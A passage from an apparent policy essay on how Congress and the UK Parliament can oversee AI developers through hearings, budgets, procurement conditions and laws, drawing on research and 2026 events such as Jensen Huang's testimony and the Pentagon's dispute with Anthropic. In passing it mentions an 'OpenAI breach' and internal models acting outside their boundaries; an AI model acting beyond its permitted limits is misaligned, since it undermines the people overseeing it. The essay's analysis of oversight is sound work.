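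Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. The two infractions in each pair came from the same two-year Congress and the same subject area, out of 42, and were similar on other measures such as press attention and the politics of the agency and committee. The infractions with hearings were 18.5% less likely to recur. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent about 47 recurrences a year, while 239 infractions continue or recur in an average year. But the pairing can only account for differences that Feinstein measured, and committees may prefer to hold hearings on problems that an agency is ready to fix. Critics can also stop raising a problem that the agency has not fixed.

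*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* measured the share of an agency's spending that goes out improperly, for instance to people who do not qualify. Members of both parties want this share to fall, so there is little disagreement about what counts as success. The study used data from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with those whose officials had not. After a hearing, an agency's rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The average rate in 2021 was 5.9%. For one highway program with $697 million in improper payments, the predicted saving was $99 million.

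That estimate depends on the method. An alternative model in the same study gives an average drop of 1.5 points, and another shows no substantial effect. Together with Feinstein's result, this suggests that hearings probably improve agencies' conduct, but usually not by much. The improper payment rate also rose in the year of a hearing, most likely because officials started looking harder. Similarly, a hearing on AI incidents could lead companies to report more of them, which would raise the count even if the models were becoming safer.

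It is unclear how much of this applies to companies. Feinstein presumes that hearings get much of their force from an implied threat of legislation. If so, hearings have little force over AI developers while Congress cannot agree on an AI law. But Feinstein also allows that public embarrassment alone might be enough, and companies can be embarrassed too.

Some evidence suggests that embarrassment by a committee can have an effect by itself. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2014), examined more than 3,500 investigative hearings over half a century and found that presidents' approval ratings fell when Congress investigated them more. In a survey experiment, the same accusation did more damage when it came from a congressional committee. AI companies do not stand for election, but they need investors and staff, and a committee's accusations might put both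 off. Kriner and Schickler also found that Congress investigates more when different parties control Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027.

Few studies have measured what hearings do to companies, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. One of the more encouraging cases is that of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the American organ transplant network under a federal contract. According to the Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators*, a group of senators established through numerous hearings and reports that UNOS's management had led to serious failures, including the discarding of usable organs. The senators recommended opening the network to other contractors, and a 2023 law adopted many of their recommendations. But UNOS depended on a government contract that Congress could open to competitors, whereas an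 AI developer would keep most of its business if it lost its federal contracts.

### The Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024

Companies can also use hearings to influence legislators. Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard 21 witnesses in six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", which lasted about 15 hours in total. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) identified three recurring ideas in the testimony that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Leach argues that these beliefs made stronger regulation seem impractical or even unpatriotic.

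Leach says the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the paper's figures do not support this. The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, while an appendix classes only eight of all 21 witnesses as purely from the industry. Three more have a mixed label, such as academia and industry, and two others had left the industry. One of the mixed cases is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed a public letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The industry was the largest group, but whether it had a majority depends on how one counts people like Bengio.

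The evidence that witnesses influenced senators is also weaker than it looks. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, as saying the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Senators may already have had these ideas, perhaps after meeting lobbyists, or got them from the news. To show that the hearings themselves influenced senators, researchers would have to compare what senators said, or what their bills contained, before and after the testimony.

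Leach's broader concern is still reasonable, because a company that keeps repeating a convenient definition may eventually see it written into law. The paper cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who studied more than fifteen hearings on privacy before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual choice and control, a definition that would leave companies free to collect data from anyone who clicks "agree".

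A committee chair can influence what the committee learns through the choice of witnesses. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which kinds they invite. Different kinds of witnesses also supply different amounts of analysis.

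The last of the six AI hearings shows how much difference this can make. Its four witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses called for whistleblower protections, better funding for government testing and standard reporting of test results. They rejected the argument that it was too early to regulate, and Toner pointed out that China was heavily regulating its own AI companies. On its own, the transcript of that hearing gives little sign that the industry controlled the discussion.

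None of these proposals has become a federal law on AI models. The hearings also failed to hold a company to its position. At the first one, in 2023, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, but in June 2026 he was telling Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approval. His 2023 testimony was an opinion about policy and did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, but the transcript lets anyone see that the position changed.

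### Four companies at Westminster

On 13 October 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former insiders, companies and officials in a single afternoon. The committee had written to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on 22 September with ten questions, and all four sent senior policy staff. The session had three panels, starting an hour apart, according to the timetable in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. The companies came next and officials last, so MPs could put the insiders' criticisms to the companies straight away and then ask officials about the companies' answers.

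The companies disagreed about whether safety rules should be compulsory. According to Infobae, Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said they should be, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious but wanted some elements to be mandatory, beginning with incident reporting. When asked directly whether Google DeepMind supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter said its priority was working on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular industries.

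The officials then described how little power they had. Henry de Zoete directs the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models before release. He said it could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute considered dangerous, and that it did not certify models as safe. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

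Much of this was already known. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had told the New York City Council that voluntary commitments were insufficient, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for stronger safeguards since September. Sherman had called Britain's approach thoughtful and sensible before another parliamentary committee in February, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The institute's weakness was also known. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a different Commons committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release.

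The session did add some useful detail. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon said that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough harmful requests and its alignment had not improved enough. He offered this as proof that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom". The example shows that the company was willing to hold back a product, but the decision was OpenAI's alone, since the institute could not have cancelled the release.

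MPs also asked what the companies would do if British intelligence agencies or the institute warned them about a dangerous model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause the model's deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Both companies added that they do not always control models that run on other firms' computers. This may be the most practically important thing MPs learned, because a law requiring developers to switch off a dangerous model would not work if they were unable to. The promises are specific enough to check later, although each company would decide for itself what evidence was convincing.

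Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told *Wired* that the session was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He already held much the same view when the committee invited the companies in September, writing then that Britain's policy framework was "not yet fit for the future", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The testimony therefore probably did not change his mind, but it may have helped him build a case that other MPs would accept.

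The day after the session, the committee announced a long-term inquiry. It promised in UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) to track commitments, return to unanswered questions and test companies' claims against independent evidence. If it does, the promises of 13 October will matter more than Altman's 2023 proposal, which nobody was assigned to follow up.

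The committee later published *Guardrails for Growth*, a report calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including a lack of legal access to models and poor protection for whistleblowers. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and block a model's deployment. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* traces some of this directly to the hearings. For example, developers had told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The committee concluded that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide what risks are acceptable.

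This is the clearest case so far of a hearing on AI developers helping to prepare a law. But a select committee cannot make the government introduce a bill, so its effect will depend on whether ministers choose to introduce one.

### Jensen Huang before the Senate

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use to train their models, but it does not train leading models itself. Its chief executive's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 is therefore only indirect evidence of how AI developers respond to hearings. It shows what a committee can get from the head of a very powerful technology company when members of both parties are hostile.

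*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate inquiry into how restricted Nvidia chips had been reaching China. In its account, senators were also interested in an alleged affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The roundup says US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. It also says that the story broke in late October, that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from President Trump.

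Huang had turned down an invitation to testify before the same committee in June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). The scandal had made another refusal much more damaging. In the first week of December, he spent nearly 12 hours with House members behind closed doors on Tuesday and more than three hours in public on Thursday. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a private interview between the two sessions.

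The main admission by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Thursday's Senate hearing was that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Journalists and government investigators had been saying this for some time, but Huang had now accepted it under oath. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". At the hearing he blamed a long supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had not found proof against Megaspeed.

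The dates Huang gave were more revealing. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he testified that in June 2025 Teter had put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Nvidia had therefore blacklisted a major customer five months before Huang said publicly that there was no diversion. He said he could not recall when he had learned about the blacklisting, but that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since sometime in 2024. He also said the affair lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, so it overlapped with both the investigations and the blacklisting. Investigators can compare these dates with Nvidia's emails and records.

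In the private interviews, the committees could test an evasive answer against the account of a second witness from the same company. Lawmakers had no such check at the Senate hearing on the OpenAI breach or at the New York hearings. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Jensen Huang kept saying he did not know or could not recall. But Teter told the same committees that Alice Huang had asked the chief executive for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request the day before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) also reports that lawmakers said the two men contradicted each other.

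Nvidia also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and developed software to help detect diverted chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Lau and colleagues report that the company began announcing new compliance measures before the testimony. A scheduled hearing may have encouraged this by giving executives a deadline for having something to show. But the government had also blacklisted Megaspeed and tightened its export rules in November, so Nvidia had other good reasons to act.

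The hearing had less visible effect on opinion and legislation. Nvidia's shares were down 1.3% that afternoon, a small drop for a company that had lost about a trillion dollars in value in November. Trump said the next day that nothing in the testimony justified removing Jensen Huang, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Leaders of both parties in the House had already supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, so if those restrictions pass, the hearing will deserve only part of the credit.

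### Are hearings theatre?

Critics of hearings say legislators use them to perform for voters. Ju Yeon Park, in *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), found that House members who grandstanded more at hearings tended to gain votes at the next election. If so, a legislator has a reason to make a speech even when a question would be more useful. At the Nvidia hearing, for example, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts told Jensen Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," which made a good clip but wasn't a request for information.

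Members also use up hearing time by performing. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews a 2025 House hearing on AI and competition with China. One member illustrated the danger of rogue AI with what was supposedly a clip from *The Matrix*. Another, Jill Tokuda, asked two other questions before raising superintelligence, and left no time for an answer. A third asked a witness about international limits on AI, but time ran out just as the witness started to discuss superintelligence. But Mowshowitz thought some questions were excellent, including one about AI systems doing their own research, and that Congress was beginning to understand the subject.

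Legislators who want attention may also do useful work to get it, and this is the best reply to the critics. In *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, Napolio and Rezaee (2023) followed the same legislators over time and argue that those with more extreme views have the strongest incentive to take part in oversight, including serious examination of how programs work. If Napolio and Rezaee are right, a committee that kept these members quiet could lose some of its most active investigators.

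A showy question can also draw out a factual claim. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Jensen Huang whether he had ever rolled over in bed and asked Alice Huang why Nvidia had just banned her company. The question was plainly written for television, but in reply Jensen Huang said that he had only learned of the ban "sometime later", which investigators can now check. Feinstein's results also include ordinary hearings, with all their speeches, and still show an improvement in agencies' conduct. Showmanship is therefore a poor reason to dismiss hearings altogether, though it strengthens the case for detailed questioning in private.

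### Staff, expertise and rival committees

Committees need to prepare in order to ask good questions, and they have limited means to do so. Feinstein notes that hundreds of committee staff work on oversight, with thousands more at bodies such as the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service. But they cover the entire federal government. Congress stopped funding its own technology experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Amy Zegart has described a similar shortage of expertise on the committees that oversee intelligence agencies.

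Committees make up for this by relying on outsiders. At the Senate hearing on the OpenAI breach, METR gave the most detailed account of what the agents had done, after its researchers had examined them on terms that OpenAI set. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Members plan to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened. This could get Congress an answer within days, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, and some of the people its members ask may work for the company responsible.

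Responsibility for AI is also spread across many committees. A Judiciary subcommittee held Blumenthal's hearings, a Homeland Security subcommittee held the one on the OpenAI breach, and the Banking Committee held Jensen Huang's. Two House committees had already questioned Huang that week. The Senate Commerce Committee handles general technology policy. A company may have to answer the same questions several times, while each committee's staff learn the subject from scratch.

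Feinstein nonetheless argues for more overlap in committees' authority. Members largely choose their own committees, so a committee's views can differ from those of Congress as a whole. A committee that fears a hearing would lead to a law it dislikes may not hold one, and if no other committee has authority over the subject, nobody will. The House subcommittee that pressed the highway safety agency in 2002 also had authority over the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearings on the commission that year, despite strong criticism from consumer groups. If several committees were responsible for AI, a company would need allies on all of them to avoid questions.

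This bears on a dispute among Democrats about how to use their new majorities. A select committee, which Congress sets up for a particular purpose, could gather technical staff in one place and keep them working on AI. In October 2026 the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, declined to rule one out for the House. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one in November to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost a leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

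The chairs have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument is reasonable. Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor. The House committee on China that questioned Jensen Huang, for example, has to rely on other committees to turn its findings into law. An AI committee with the same limits could become very good at investigating while legislation stalled in other committees. Giving it sole authority over AI would fix that, but would also create the risk Feinstein describes and give companies a single set of members to lobby.

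A select committee that shares authority with the existing ones looks like the better option. It could employ the specialists and pass on their findings, and other chairs could still investigate if it became too friendly with the industry. It would not reduce duplicated hearings, and it would need the cooperation of the chairs who oppose it. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI, or agreed on which of their many proposals should become law.

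## Budgets and government contracts

Congress has not agreed on a law for AI models, but every year it must decide what the federal government may spend. It does so in two steps. An authorization is a law that permits an activity, often with a limit on its cost, and an appropriation is a law that supplies the money.

Authorizations and appropriations do not always match. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, although no law had established it. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed about $100 million, according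 to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Even if his bill passed, CAISI would get no more money until Congress also voted for a larger appropriation.

### Why a budget disciplines an agency but not a company

Congress can make an agency act by withholding some of its money, because the agency has few other sources. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, is replacing its electronic health records system. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization* (2026) describes a Senate proposal to withhold a quarter of the program's fiscal 2027 money, about $1.03 billion, until the department sends Congress a report with new cost estimates, a schedule for every site and details of any harm to patients.

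Congress can sometimes reach a company this way too. In August 2026 the department raised the limit on its records contract with Oracle from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion. Lawmakers questioned both the department and Oracle. Oracle had good reason to cooperate, with $17 billion at stake, and gave them a breakdown of the increase.

The president proposes agency budgets, but Congress can ignore the proposals, and mostly did for fiscal 2026, when the Trump administration wanted deep cuts at several science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $854 million for NIST. House appropriators proposed about $1.3 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion.

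An AI developer gets its money from investors and customers instead. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to its securities filing. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of CAISI's yearly budget roughly every 80 minutes.

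Federal contracts are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, or about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter alone. Civilian agencies spent about $67.9 billion on information technology in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about the same amount in a year, and AI models account for only part of the agencies' spending.

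### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using them, according to Mondaq's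 *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was illegal. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The difference is partly due to how Congress wrote the two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforced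 restrictions the government disliked.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, citing comments by Trump and Hegseth and an internal Pentagon memo. The Washington majority found that the government acted because of the contract dispute, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

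Congress had written both laws, but Trump and Hegseth decided when to use them. Power over government contracts is usually divided in a similar way, with Congress supplying the money and setting general rules while officials choose suppliers and negotiate terms. In this case, the officials were also pushing for fewer restrictions. A legislator who wants to use contracts to make AI safer can't assume that the officials negotiating them share that goal.

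The pressure did not work either, at least on the point in dispute, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not give way. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract, though it has an interest in showing harm. Investors do not seem to have been put off. The Washington majority noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and the record share sale came two months after the ruling.

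### What Congress did about military AI

In the weeks before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill in June, several members of Congress, mainly Democrats, proposed rules for military AI. Their bills dealt with autonomous weapons, and some also included protections against domestic surveillance. Anthropic's dispute was over the same two subjects and probably helped prompt the bills, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

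The committee largely adopted a version by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though the draft would still allow its use in choosing nuclear targets.

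These rules would bind the Pentagon, but developers would also have to build systems that met them in order to supply it. They would give Anthropic only part of what it wanted. The draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Since the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful use", Congress could settle much of the argument by making the disputed uses unlawful, but the committee did not go that far.

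### AI and chips in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

The defense bill (the National Defense Authorization Act) has passed every year for half a century, so legislators try to attach measures, often called riders, that might never pass on their own. Supporters of overriding state AI laws have tried this too.

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's total cost. Leaders of the two chambers later negotiated a final version in private. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that three measures on chips had received the last approval they needed to be included in the final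 version. The leaders had not yet published the text.

| Measure | What it would do | Whom it would bind | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries | Chipmakers and data center operators | Cleared for the final bill |
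| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad | Chip exporters | Cleared for the final bill |
| MATCH Act | Further restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips | Equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML | Cleared for the final bill |
| Military AI rules | Require human supervision of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, and its suppliers indirectly | In the Senate committee's draft |
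| AI incident reporting | Track and fix faults in the Pentagon's AI systems | The Pentagon | In the version the House passed |

The chip measures would do little to change how American developers train or test their models. They may help these companies by making it harder for Chinese competitors to get computing power. The government could use the incident program to learn about faults in models it buys, but not in models a company keeps to itself.

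Attaching a measure to the defense bill also lets a few people remove it. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and it was removed. In 2026, with Nvidia in the middle of a scandal, the chip measures survived the negotiations. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval shortly before he opened the Senate hearing on 3 December. At that hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act.

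The prospect of a law may already have changed Nvidia's conduct. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, when the Chip Security Act was close to inclusion, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips. Nvidia was also under other pressure by then.

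### Conditions and bans on what the government buys

Congress can also set conditions in spending bills. So far, those on AI have mostly required agencies to write reports. Under provisions passed in February 2026, for example, the Federal Communications Commission had to brief Congress on illegal AI-generated robocalls within 60 days, and the Treasury had to report on its use of AI against money laundering within 270 days (Mondaq, *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package*, 2026). These provisions can help Congress learn how agencies use AI, but they don't impose requirements on the companies that build it.

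A November 2026 proposal from Senate appropriators could affect an AI developer more directly, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety. It would limit the Pentagon's use of money for contracts awarded without competition. The committee had complained about two Space Force programs whose awards, worth $4.16 billion and $2.29 billion, went to SpaceX, now part of SpaceXAI. Congress had not enacted the proposal, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Together the two awards are worth more than 30 times Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Congress therefore has more financial leverage over SpaceXAI than over Anthropic, if it is willing to use a company's rocket and satellite business to influence its AI.

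The strictest condition is a ban, such as the one Congress put in a December 2022 spending law to keep TikTok off federal devices. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced in October 2026 would do something similar to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would probably have little effect on the Chinese developers, who give these models away, but it would affect American software companies that build products on them and want federal customers. By mid-November the bill had only been sent to a committee.

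A weakness of all these conditions is that they bind only companies that want the government's business. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract rather than accept terms it objected to, and a developer that disliked a safety requirement could do the same.

Supporters of procurement conditions reply that government purchases also set standards for other buyers. The Anthropic case offers some support. The Pentagon's ban applies to contractors only in their work on federal contracts, but many use the same staff and software for all their customers. A contractor may not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude. According to National Law Review, some will probably drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. A safety requirement could spread in the same way if contractors found it simpler to use one approved model for everything. But these contractors were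 responding to the threat of losing federal work. Buyers without such work, including most of the public, would have no similar reason to follow the government's lead.

### Tax relief and power for data centers

Developers need data centers, which need land, electricity and permits. This gives legislatures some influence even over a company that sells nothing to the government.

The data center bills Congress has considered so far aim mainly to protect households and the environment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give data centers tax benefits only if they met efficiency and sustainability standards, and would make them disclose their energy and water use. Representative Greg Landsman's bill would make data centers pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. A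 broader bill from Senator Shelley Moore Capito and others would change federal permitting and tell the energy regulator to protect other customers from costs that data centers create. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up the Capito bill. None of the three bills had become law by that date.

Bills like these could make new computing power more expensive or slower to build, which might delay the training of larger models. They would not make developers test their models more carefully. A legislature could try to encourage that by reserving tax relief for companies that let outsiders examine their models. It would have to write the condition carefully, because developers often rent computing power and the company claiming the relief might not be the one that trained the model. States and cities also compete for investment, so a developer could look for a place with easier terms.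 Local voters have generally preferred to restrict construction.

The government could also build its own AI infrastructure, which would let it decide who uses the computers and on what terms. The Trump administration asked for $46 billion to do this, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. House appropriators called the administration's wider use of reconciliation for defense "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of other one-off defense requests into the regular yearly bill. Funding the infrastructure yearly would give Congress more chances to change the terms of its use.

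### Paying for the people who test models

The administration's request for CAISI is far smaller than that $46 billion. It would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, puts current funding at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14%. Congress had not passed the relevant spending bill by early December, and a temporary measure was keeping the government open until 11 December.

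More money would help CAISI hire. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that people with the right skills can earn far more in the private sector. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported Obernolte's amendment for $100 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a better-funded body can do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) at about eight times. Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three recent models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. Voluntary testing probably changes developers' conduct mainly by letting them fix weaknesses before release. Funding may not explain the whole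 difference, since the British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government.

CAISI also had problems besides funding in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration later renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the center's findings, while others hoped it would bring more attention and money.

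Congress could therefore pay for more tests and never see the results. It could hold back part of the money until the assessments arrive, as the Senate proposes to do with the veterans' health records. The threat would be weaker here, because an administration that did not want the tests might not mind losing the money.

Even if CAISI published its results, no one would have to act on them. When the administration blocked two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's in 2026, CAISI was only marginally involved, according to Transformer, and neither officials nor companies were legally required to follow its advice. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, in line with what Sam Altman told Congress in June. A larger CAISI would tell the government more about OpenAI's models, but it could not keep one off the market without a new law.

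## Passing laws and recording votes

A committee that questions an AI developer has to know what to ask. In August 2026 Greg Casar asked OpenAI how often its internal models had acted outside their boundaries, but he knew to ask only because OpenAI had already disclosed one case. A law can require every developer to report each serious incident to an agency, whether or not any legislator has heard of it, and impose fines on those that don't. A reporting law would also apply no matter who chairs a committee, whereas Josh Hawley's questions to OpenAI will lose most of their force when he loses his subcommittee in January 2027.

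Such a law relies on the company to report its own incidents. This helps because few outsiders can see inside a developer, but it also lets the company decide first what counts as an incident. A lot therefore depends on how the law defines one.

### State laws on AI safety

Congress has passed very little that binds AI developers. The law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August 2026. That was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing real or AI-generated intimate images without the subject's consent. The rules on catastrophic risk have come from the states.

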